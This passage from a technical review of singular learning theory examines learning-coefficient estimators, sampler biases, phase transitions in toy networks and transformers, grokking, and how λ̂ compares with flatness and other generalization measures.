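But Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among the best solutions, and Lau and colleagues compared it with estimates at randomly chosen ones. In the example with target zero, W1 can be zero while W2 is invertible. All 100 entries of W1 then have to stay at zero, so the local coefficient is 50. An estimate of 50 would be correct there, but it would look a third too high compared with the formula's 37.5.

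In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) fixed this by generating solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate. They tested five samplers on "special" solutions, which have the lowest λ, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. They also used "generic" solutions, which are less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

Plain SGLD estimated λ accurately at generic solutions but underestimated it at special ones. Many of its runs also diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the right order. They overestimated λ at generic solutions, though their estimates varied less. So a sampler's bias can depend on how degenerate the solution is, which is a problem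 for any experiment that compares solutions of different degeneracy.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all, while plain SGLD can return a number that is plausible but wrong. RMSProp-SGLD also gave more consistent estimates over training on attention heads (components of a language model), but nobody knows the true values there.

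No one has proved that these samplers are accurate. Existing guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, typically no faster than linearly with distance from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for these guarantees to apply. Mathematicians had already proved that the version of the algorithm without batches diverges when the gradient grows this fast.

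A sampler can still work, as the loss w⁴ shows. With nβ = 10,000, ε = 10⁻⁶ and no pull, if |w| exceeds 10, each gradient step overshoots by more than the last and the run diverges. Typical samples lie about 0.06 from the minimum, so in practice the noise never carries the weight that far, but a proof about infinitely long runs has to allow for the possibility. Hitchcock and Hoogland call instead for guarantees about sampling near a solution, and say that the success of local sampling has no theoretical explanation yet.

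Watanabe's theorem also assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, while the Gaussian pull only makes distant weights unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this difference does not change λ for suitable γ, but they have not proved it.

### Noise from small batches

Cai's paper deals with another estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019:

λ̂ = (nβ)²·(variance of the loss among the sampled weights).

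Imai's formula does not need the loss at w*, which is an advantage in the middle of training. But losses measured on small batches vary even when the weights are fixed. This noise averages out in the standard formula, while in Imai's formula it adds to the variance and gets multiplied by (nβ)².

Cai measured the loss several times at each sampled setting, used the spread to estimate the noise, and subtracted it. In a test on the loss w² with artificial noise, where λ is 1/2, the uncorrected estimate was 6.8 and the corrected estimate was 0.58. Most of the remaining difference from 1/2 comes from the step size, since the exact value for that sampler is 0.55.

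The correction can reverse a conclusion. Cai trained a small image network on handwritten digits five times. Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559 while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

The estimate from the standard formula rose or fell depending on the reference loss. With the loss at the current weights, the estimate rose from 253 to 373 over the same period. With the lowest loss seen during sampling, it fell from 117 to 91. An experimenter could therefore report that the network was becoming either more complex or simpler.

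The corrected estimate rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and pull strength, but the average rise ranged from 5.5 to 101 depending on pull strength. The method corrects only the loss measurement, not the noise that small batches add to the sampler's steps. Cai therefore presents the result as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen scale, not as a measurement of λ.

### Implausible values in large networks

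Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They list three problems with current practice:

- The conditions in the convergence proofs for SGLD do not hold for all neural networks.
- The estimates change with the temperature, although in principle the factor nβ should cancel its effect. The standard choice, β = 1/log n, did not give stable estimates for these models.
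- The estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights.

The last point is a problem because if λ is 500 and n is a billion, the complexity term λ log n is only about 10,400 nats, or 15,000 bits, which is less than two kilobytes. A large language model surely stores more than that about its training data. The bounded term of the free energy could account for the rest, but then λ would no longer be the main measure of complexity.

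The settings may explain part of it. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so γ/(nβ) was 10. On a quadratic loss, a direction with a Hessian eigenvalue of 10 would add 1/4 to λ̂ instead of 1/2, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 would add only 0.005. The runs were also short, at 100 or 200 steps, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for the deep linear networks. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end processor.

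Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, using the same settings, and hope that the temperature affects them all equally. They also check the estimates against how far each model can be compressed. This independent measure can support a ranking, but it cannot show that λ̂ has the right size.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the exponent and instead estimates the volume of weight space around a network in which the network's behavior stays nearly the same. This takes only a few samples, and the network does not need to be at a minimum. But the method measures the volume at one chosen tolerance, so it does not show how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

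### Whether λ̂ measures the theory's λ

A harder problem, which would remain even with a perfect sampler, is that λ describes the limit of infinite data, while λ̂ describes the loss at one temperature. Vaintrob argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the two are largely unrelated in realistic networks, even for Bayesian learning.

One argument is that exact singularities are fragile. A loss of w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding any positive multiple of w², however small, raises λ to 1/2. In a real network, such additions could come from rounding errors or from neurons that only approximate the function they need to compute. An idle neuron, for example, is a singularity only if using it could not improve the predictions at all. These additions do not remove symmetries built into the architecture, such as the scaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, but Vaintrob considers the effect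 of those symmetries small compared with what experiments measure.

Another obstacle is that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the theory's formulas hold grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often do not occur, and asks only that nobody assume the formulas hold.

Even with two weights and an exact singularity, λ̂ can converge to λ extremely slowly. For the loss u²v², λ is 1/2, but Cai calculates that the multiplicity lowers λ̂ to about 0.43 at nβ = 10,000. Cai's formula gives λ̂ = 0.49 only when nβ is about 10⁴¹.

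Vaintrob also points out, as do Lau and colleagues, that λ̂ is a heat capacity, a familiar quantity from physics. If the excess loss is an energy and 1/(nβ) a temperature, the heat capacity is the rate at which the average energy rises with temperature. Imai's variance formula gives exactly this rate. The standard λ̂ is the average energy divided by the temperature, which is the same number whenever the two are proportional. A heat capacity exists whether or not the loss has a singularity, so a useful measurement of λ̂ does not by itself support singular learning theory.

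### A near-singular loss

The following example tests how serious the fragility is. Take a single weight with the loss

w⁴ + 0.01w².

Very close to zero, the w² term is larger, so λ is 1/2. Farther out the w⁴ term is larger, and the two are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. With β = 1, the samples reach about that far when n is 10,000. Calculating λ̂ directly, with no pull and no sampling error, gives:

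| n | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

Applying the correct λ to a thousand examples would overestimate λ̂ by about two thirds, so the strict limit is misleading there, as Vaintrob says. But the singular loss w⁴ has a λ of 1/4, which is a good approximation at realistic amounts of data even though the true loss is not singular. If the quadratic term is 0.001w² instead of 0.01w², the change happens at around a million examples instead of 10,000. Singularities therefore remain relevant despite being fragile, if the terms that destroy them are small enough for the amount of data.

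The temperature also matters in this example. With β = 1/log n, the value 0.37 would appear at about 117,000 examples instead of 10,000. The two estimators also disagree during the change. When nβ is 10,000, Imai's formula gives 0.33 and the standard one gives 0.37.

### Singular values without a gap

In Vaintrob's matrix example, no singular approximation works. The product of two matrices has to equal a target matrix, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large networks with less compute. The target's singular values s₁, s₂, … measure the strengths of its separate input–output patterns. If some of them are exactly zero, the target has lower rank and singular learning theory makes a definite prediction.

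In trained networks, the small singular values are not zero. An advocate of the theory could choose a cutoff, treat every singular value below it as zero, and apply the theory to the simplified target. This works only if the data clearly reveal the patterns with singular values above the cutoff and none of those below it. A pattern with singular value s becomes detectable when the number of samples n is well above 1/s², in units where the noise has variance 1.

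Suppose the first 100 singular values are 1 and the rest are 0.001. The approximation then works for any n well above 1 and well below a million. But Vaintrob reports that most singular values in trained networks roughly follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.5, then 1/sᵢ² is i. With a cutoff after the 100th value, n would have to be much larger than 100 and much smaller than 101. Moving the cutoff does not help, because new patterns keep becoming visible as n grows.

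Vaintrob concludes that the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong in this case. Vaintrob omits most of the calculation and acknowledges that learning a low-rank product may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. But the argument about the missing gap does not depend on the details. The near-singular loss meets the condition of a clear separation between large and small effects, and the power law does not. Vaintrob's other example, a mean-field account of grokking, also has a free energy that no single singular solution controls.

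### Replies and an alternative for fixed data

Murfet replied to Skalse that whether the formulas hold at a given n is an empirical question. That is also a fair answer to the worst-case argument, but it means that each application needs its own evidence. The free energy formula's success in a toy network does not show that it will hold in a language model.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) use a generalization of singular values to break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, called modes. Under certain assumptions, they prove that λ̂ is insensitive to modes below a threshold. In practice, λ̂ therefore describes a simplified version of the data, and the temperature controls how much detail that version includes.

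This explains why the estimates depend on temperature and why they are sensible at weights that are not exact minima. It also supports part of Vaintrob's point, because λ̂ is then not the λ of the true distribution. If there is a large gap between the strengths of the modes, the simplified distribution stays the same over a range of temperatures and the theory can make predictions about it. If the strengths follow a power law, the simplified distribution changes whenever the temperature does.

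A different response is to drop the limit of infinite data. Hodgkinson and colleagues do this in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) for models that have more parameters than data points and fit the data perfectly. They show that each such model has a counterpart with fewer parameters than data points that gives the data the same overall probability. They use this to derive a score for comparing models, which accounts for the prior and the model's geometry.

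In this setting, fitting n numbers exactly imposes n conditions on the weights. If the conditions are independent, the squared training error rises quadratically in n directions and is flat in the others. The exponent for the training loss is then n/2 at every such solution, or 25,000 for 50,000 examples, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Which solutions are favored depends on the prior and on how steeply the loss rises, which singular learning theory puts in the bounded term. In a second 2023 paper, Hodgkinson and colleagues derived a PAC-Bayes bound on test error from their criterion. The bound depends on the curvature of the loss and the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, among other things, so this alternative is closer to the flatness and kernel theories.

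### A checklist for experiments

An experiment can use λ̂ as a measuring instrument without testing singular learning theory. Six questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the experimenters derive a value of λ, a ranking of solutions or a growth rate such as n^Δλ from the theory before they measured anything?
2. Does their sampler recover known values of λ in models of similar size and at similarly degenerate solutions?
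3. Is the network close enough to a minimum for the formula to apply?
4. Does the result survive changes in step size, chain length and pull?
5. Does λ̂ stay roughly constant when nβ changes by a factor of a hundred, apart from the slow drift due to multiplicity, and do the standard and variance formulas agree?
6. Would half the effective dimensionality, or another measure from a rival theory, have given a different result?

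Lau and colleagues' experiment on ResNet18, an image network, shows how to apply the list. They trained the network on CIFAR10 with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. The theory does not predict these effects, because a Bayesian posterior does not include these settings. Nobody knows the network's true λ. λ̂ is a useful instrument because it changes with training choices that improve accuracy, but theories based on flatness or on SGD's noise can explain the same results.

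## Tests on sudden changes during learning

Singular learning theory predicts the order in which a Bayesian learner should adopt solutions as data accumulate. Accuracy counts for more in the free energy as the number of examples n grows, so a solution that takes over later must have a lower loss. It must also have a higher learning coefficient λ, because otherwise it would have won from the start. So the posterior should jump from simpler, less accurate solutions to more complex, more accurate ones. If the bounded terms cancel, a jump that lowers the loss by ΔL and raises λ by Δλ comes where

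n/log n = Δλ/ΔL.

The left side grows with n, so each jump in a series must lower the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the jump before it.

Any rule that trades accuracy against complexity predicts a similar pattern. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, also favors larger models as data accumulate. But it gives two solutions of the same network the same penalty, so it cannot predict that the simpler one should be favored first. Singular learning theory gives each solution its own λ and uses these values to predict where the jump should occur.

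### Jumps over training time

Most reported jumps happen during training, which Watanabe's theorems do not cover. Even if SGD's noise approximated a posterior, the quantity that stands in for the sample size n would stay constant throughout training at a fixed batch size and learning rate. Advocates therefore rely on an analogy in which the number of examples processed so far plays the role of n.

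An older explanation of such jumps needs no posterior. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Take the chain with one hidden neuron, which predicts w2·w1·x, and let the target be s·x. If both weights start out small and equal, the product u = w1·w2 follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

under gradient descent with very small steps. Near the saddle at zero, u barely moves for a long time and then rises quickly. Starting from one millionth, it reaches half its final value at t ≈ 7 if s is 1, and at t ≈ 58 if s is 0.1. A network with one chain of each kind, for two unrelated inputs, will therefore show two separate drops in loss. With each drop it fits one more pattern, so its complexity rises in steps while the loss falls in steps, all on a fixed set of data.

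SGD sometimes moves in steps from simple to complex solutions. Jacot and colleagues named this saddle-to-saddle dynamics in 2021, in work on deep linear networks, and Abbe and colleagues proved something similar in 2023 for a class of nonlinear models. Both singular learning theory and the saddle-to-saddle account can therefore explain these steps.

### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a model small enough to compare the formula with direct sampling. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then estimates all six inputs from those two. In each example, one input has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The network has 18 parameters: two weights for each input, which form an arrow in the plane, and one bias for each output.

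In the best solutions found, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents only five. In the "5+" variant of the pentagon, the network's output for the sixth input is always that input's average value, 1/12.

For these solutions, λ is half the number of conditions the parameters have to meet. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so the hexagon's 18 parameters have to meet 17 conditions and λ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary somewhat without changing the output, which leaves 14 conditions and a λ of 7. The 5+ solution needs an exact bias and an arrow of length zero, so it has 17 conditions and a λ of 8.5.

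| Solution | λ | Loss | Contribution of the prior to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The last column is part of the bounded term and reflects the prior, which favors small weights, while the hexagon needs larger ones. The formula puts the jump from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples with this column included and at about 445 without it. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior on ten random datasets for each size and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The jump is not very sharp at this scale. By the formula, the odds shift from 10 to 1 for the pentagon at about 470 examples to 10 to 1 for the hexagon at about 730.

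This is the best quantitative match in the literature on these jumps, since nobody fitted λ or the losses to the samples. (One detail needs care. The probability model as written puts half the squared error in the exponent, while the calculation uses all of it. With the half, the predicted jump would move to about 1,300 examples, so the match requires that the sampler also used the full squared error.)

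The result is clear evidence against the classical penalty, which gives both solutions the same d/2 of 9. Only the losses and the prior would then distinguish them, and the jump would come at 134 examples. The result is not evidence against flatness theories based on the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. Around all three solutions, the loss rises as a sum of squares in some directions and is flat in the rest, so half the number of nonzero eigenvalues is also 7, 8.5 and 8.5. As Chen, Lau and colleagues point out, calculating the free energy of such solutions does not require Watanabe's more sophisticated mathematics.

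SGD followed the theory less closely. In 30 runs, networks started near a square and trained on 1,000 examples, and about a quarter of the runs made a sudden transition. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss stayed for long periods at values matching the known polygons, and at each transition it fell while the estimate λ̂ rose. Runs moved between several versions of the square, then to the pentagon, and from there to 5+. No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon.

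So SGD never made the one jump that sampling had confirmed. The formula puts the jump from the square to the pentagon at about 380 examples, but Chen, Lau and colleagues warn against reading much into their comparison below 400. SGD's jump from the pentagon to 5+ is stranger, because 5+ has less posterior weight than either the pentagon or the hexagon at the 1,000 examples SGD had. By the values in the table, 5+ has about a thirtieth of the pentagon's weight at that point, while the hexagon has roughly 1,700 times the pentagon's weight. The weight of 5+ doesn't pass the pentagon's until about 1,600 examples, and by then the hexagon is far ahead of both.

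The proposed "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" connects the two kinds of jump: whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior's preference between those two also switches at some number of examples. The step to 5+ fits the hypothesis because the posterior switches at 1,600 examples. But the hypothesis does not require that number to match the number of examples used in training, or either solution to be the one with the highest posterior probability. For two of the early transitions between squares, the paper's own analysis could not determine whether a switch exists. Saddle-to-saddle theory explains the falling loss and rising complexity equally well, and it is also consistent with a network taking the nearest path to lower loss and missing the best solution.

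### Stages in small transformers

In larger networks, researchers track the estimate λ̂ during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a language model (about three million weights) and a transformer that learned linear regression (about 50,000 weights). They marked a boundary wherever the λ̂ curve leveled off, which divided each model's training into five stages, and then looked for changes in the network that coincided with the stages.

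The language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, in about 900 steps. It then learned common sequences of three and four fragments, up to step 6,500. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it built a two-part circuit that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts the fragment that followed it. The regression model first learned to ignore its input and predict zero, then learned to infer the rule from the examples in its prompt, and later became worse at this for unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either model.

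The researchers fixed a rule for drawing stage boundaries from the λ̂ curve alone, which is a safeguard, and training from other random starts gave similar stages. The theory did not predict how many stages there would be, what the network would learn in each, or when. The researchers interpreted the stages afterwards by trying a range of measurements, so they were fitting an explanation to known results. A theory that networks learn frequent patterns first would have led to a similar explanation.

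In the regression model, λ̂ showed clear boundaries between stages that statistics of the Hessian did not, which favors λ̂ as a measuring tool. But λ̂ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and between steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues say that neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor the standard jump in singular learning theory accounts for this. Singular learning theory allows such a stage, because a lower λ at equal loss lowers the free energy, but it does not predict when one should occur. During the decline in the regression model, many weights in the layers that rescale the network's internal signals went to zero. This resembles the stochastic collapse described by Chen, Kunin and colleagues, which depends on learning rate and batch size.

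Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) came closer to a test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each prompt contained up to 16 input–output pairs from a linear rule with eight coefficients, and the rule came from a fixed list of M rules. A network can do well by memorizing the list and identifying which rule applies, or by estimating the rule from scratch with ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules outside the list. For any finite M, memorizing gives the lower loss, but the gap shrinks as M grows.

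Panwar and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that for medium-sized lists, networks first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues explained this with the loss–complexity trade-off:

- With few rules, memorizing should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should go straight there.
- With a medium number, memorizing should have the lower loss but the higher λ, so ridge regression should come first and then give way.
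- With many rules, memorizing should have a much higher λ for a tiny gain in accuracy, so the network should stay with ridge regression for a very long time.

The explanation came after the phenomenon was observed, but it had a consequence that could still be tested. If it was right, λ̂ for the memorizing networks should rise with M and overtake the λ̂ of ridge regression at about the list size where the detour begins. The measurements showed both. The detour was clear for lists of 16 to 128 rules and partial for lists of 6 and 8. Networks with 362 rules or more ended at ridge regression.

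Two details fit less well. Above 32 rules, λ̂ for the memorizing networks stopped rising, possibly because those networks had not fully memorized the list. Bayesian selection also implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but could not decide between them.

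Even the successful check distinguishes singular learning theory only from accounts with no measure of complexity. Description length would also rank memorizing as simpler than ridge regression for short lists of rules and more complex for long ones, because memorizing 128 rules means storing 1,024 coefficients, while ridge regression stores none.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Chris Elliott and colleagues, extends the free energy formula to this setting. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss, and the number of recorded episodes replaces n. The proof requires that no episode's reward can exceed the optimal expected reward from its starting position. This holds when the environment is deterministic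 and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies at which training pauses short of the optimum, a further condition on the variance must be checked case by case.

Elliott and colleagues predict that in networks trained in the usual way, regret should fall in sudden steps between plateaus and λ̂ should rise at each step. They have no proof that the theorem behind these predictions carries over to such networks. They acknowledge that others had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the second prediction is the informative one.

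In one test, neural networks learned to steer a simulated mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the others. The networks first learned to move up or left with equal probability, whatever they saw. Later they headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally they went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the estimated local learning coefficient (λ̂) averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three phases.

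The rise agrees with the prediction, and in this case a theorem preceded the measurement. But similar rises were already known in supervised learning, and the order of the phases has a simpler explanation. Early in training, the corner is the most reliable source of reward, so the strongest gradients push the policy toward it. By any reasonable measure, a policy that responds to the position of the cheese is also more complex than one that ignores it. In some settings the networks skipped the middle phase. Within the last phase, λ̂ drifted downward in every run although the policy hardly changed, a decline similar to the one in the transformers.

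### Grokking

In grokking, the late jump from memorizing to generalizing, λ seems to change in the opposite direction. Advocates of singular learning theory interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a low λ. The usual task is addition modulo p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, and the network trains on only some of the possible sums.

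Since both solutions fit the training data, the leading terms favor the low-λ solution for every n and produce no jump. Carroll and colleagues note that the theory can describe such a transition only by including lower-order terms. For example, if bounded lower-order terms favor the memorizing solution by 10 and the generalizing solution's λ is lower by 2, the posterior switches when 2 log n reaches 10, at about 148 examples. Even then, the switch depends on the amount of data, which does not change while a network groks.

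*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, uses singular learning theory to explain which solution is preferred. It attributes when training reaches that solution to the dynamics of SGD, which they measure but do not derive.

For the first question they calculated λ for networks with one hidden layer of K neurons that square their input. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so each neuron contributes 3p − 1 conditions. For a typical solution that uses all its neurons,

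λ = ½K(3p − 1).

In networks trained with various values of p and K, λ̂ at the end of training grew linearly with both, as the formula implies. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the number of weights, d = 3pK, also grows linearly with both. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, only 0.6% below d/2.

The formulas also give the generalizing solution a higher λ than the memorizing one, the opposite of the ranking the account needs. For memorizing, Cullen and colleagues treat the hidden weights as frozen at their starting values and count only conditions on the output weights. For the same p and K, this gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100, far below the value for the generalizing solution. The two values are not really comparable, because the memorizing one leaves out most of the weights. Cullen and colleagues add that a solution with fewer effective neurons has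 a lower λ. To get below even the upper memorizing value, the generalizing network could use only about a third of its neurons. Yet λ̂ kept growing with width although networks of every width generalized, so they concluded that wide networks are not just small ones with idle neurons added.

The measurements during training are more favorable to singular learning theory. In 100 runs, λ̂ rose to a peak while test performance was poor and then fell as test accuracy rose sharply, even though Cullen and colleagues computed it from the training data alone. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, an ordinary measure of flatness, followed nearly the same course. The two measures diverged only after the network had finished generalizing, when λ̂ kept falling and the eigenvalue sum rose. λ̂ was therefore no better than flatness at indicating the transition while it was happening.

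An earlier project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), found that λ̂ grew linearly with the modulus p in one-layer networks that generalized. But a reader of the post looked at λ̂ over the first checkpoints, where the test loss rises and then drops sharply, and could not tell from it when generalization began. The reader suggested that the falling training loss might explain the changes in λ̂.

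If free energy also governed the timing of transitions, that timing should vary systematically with the size of the drop in free energy. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a rule borrowed from chemistry, in which the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The slope had the expected sign, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times. A repeat with 60 networks of the polygon type was inconclusive, and the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. In chemistry, reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, and neither experiment measured that height.

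### Rival accounts of grokking

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, also describe a Bayesian learner, but with mean-field theory. In one of their two models, the target depends on a single direction in the input space, partly through a cubic term. The key quantity is Φ, the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and that direction. The probability of a given overlap is proportional to

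exp(−d·S(Φ)),

where d is now the number of inputs and S is a function that they calculate. With little data, S has its only minimum at Φ = 0, and the neurons know nothing about the target. At a threshold, two more minima appear near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 that are just as deep, and some neurons move there while others stay behind. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water droplets forming in vapor. With still more data, all the neurons line up with the target.

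The depths of the minima, multiplied by d, determine the outcome of this competition. The result doesn't involve a λ log n term or depend on a singularity. This does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, because the theorem assumes a fixed network as n goes to infinity, while Rubin and colleagues let the amount of data, the width and the number of inputs grow together. Their limit may be closer to practice.

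Their theory says where the threshold lies. It depends on the combination

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴·d·N),

where N is the width, σ² the noise variance and σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. For one version of the cubic target, the threshold is u ≈ 30.2. Doubling the width, with everything else fixed, therefore means that the network needs about 1.4 times as much data. In simulations, the calculated distribution of the neurons' weights agreed well with the measured one on both sides of the transition. The second model is modular addition with squaring neurons, the same kind of network that Cullen and colleagues used.

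This account describes the state after training has settled, so, like singular learning theory, it does not explain a delay. The approximation behind its formulas also removes the gap between training and test performance that people notice in grokking. Rubin and colleagues show that gap only in experiments with finite datasets.

Accounts based on weight norms do address the delay. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once a network has memorized its data, the loss hardly changes the weights, but the decay continues. If a general rule can produce the same outputs with smaller weights, the network slowly drifts toward it. In the simplest version, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, weights halve in about 690 steps if the loss does not counteract the decay. With a decay strength of 0.1, halving takes about 6,900 steps.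 The delay should therefore grow as the decay gets weaker. In 2023, Liu and colleagues linked grokking to weight norms on images, text, molecules and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues argued in the same year that the general solution is more efficient but slower to learn, and described conditions under which a network groks only partly or later loses its ability to generalize.

Other researchers attribute the delay to a slow start in learning features. The network first fits the data in the lazy regime, with its hidden neurons nearly unchanged, and only later enters the rich regime. Cullen and colleagues base their memorizing solution on this account.

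Saddle-to-saddle theory explains less about grokking, because it accounts for drops in the training loss, and a grokking network has already fitted its training data before its test performance improves. Grokking may not require singularities. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported similar delays in linear regression, where different parameters always give different predictions, given enough varied data.

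### How the accounts compare

As before, "predicts" means that a result follows from the account's own equations, and "allows" means that the result needs a further assumption. The mean-field column refers to Rubin and colleagues' theory.

| Observation | Singular learning theory | Saddle-to-saddle | Mean-field | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples | predicts | silent | silent | silent |
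| During SGD, loss falls in steps while λ̂ rises | allows | predicts | silent | silent |
| λ̂ falls late in training without a loss of accuracy | allows | silent | silent | allows |
| Neurons line up with the target above a threshold amount of data | allows | silent | predicts | silent |
| Test accuracy jumps long after the network fits its training data | silent | silent | silent | predicts |

Only the result in the first row distinguishes singular learning theory from these three rivals, and it concerns a Bayesian learner with 18 parameters. Counting Hessian eigenvalues gives the same answer in that case. None of these studies sampled the posterior around a jump where singular learning theory and the eigenvalue count would give different answers.

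## Whether the coefficient tracks test error and compressibility better than rival measures

Even without a theory of sudden jumps, the estimate λ̂ would be useful if it could predict, from the training data alone, which of several trained networks will do best on new data. Many older measures are supposed to predict this too, so λ̂ has to do it better.

### What a fair contest needs

Yiding Jiang and colleagues set the pattern for such comparisons in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 networks, varying the batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimizer, and the strength of weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which reflects how often a measure ranks pairs of networks in the same order as their generalization gap (test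 loss minus training loss). A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance.

A single τ over all the networks can mislead. If deeper networks had both higher values of the measure and larger gaps, the measure could score well just by tracking depth. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) describes Jiang's remedy of computing τ while varying one setting at a time, then averaging the results. Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should also report the result for the worst setting, because an average can still hide a setting where the measure fails.

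The networks also need similar training losses. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights moves the loss toward zero and flattens the loss surface around them without changing any predicted class. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this reduces sharpness, even in a linear model. λ̂ would fall for the same reason. Finally, the rival measures have to be computed on the same networks.

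No study appears to have tested whether λ̂ tracks test error and compressibility better than rival measures. The closest is Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiment, where the changes to learning rate, batch size and momentum that lowered λ̂ also raised test accuracy. But Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that these three settings all control the noise in SGD, so the three trends may reflect a single effect.

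### Why no sharpness measure works for all data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested "adaptive" sharpness, which moves each weight in proportion to its size. For 56 vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

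They also trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter networks did better. Across all the ResNets, τ was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, whether or not a higher rate helped.

A simple model shows why no single measure suits all data. Its coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢ·vᵢ, so each input has its own one-neuron chain. With suitable scaling, average sharpness at a solution is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. If the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both fit the training data, the first solution has lower average sharpness (1 versus 1.6) but higher worst-case sharpness (1 versus 0.4). Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few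 inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when they all do.

The learning coefficient λ does not solve this problem. Each input contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true coefficient is zero, so with 200 inputs λ is 100 for every target. Only the multiplicity depends on how many true coefficients are zero.

### Rival measures in 2025 and 2026

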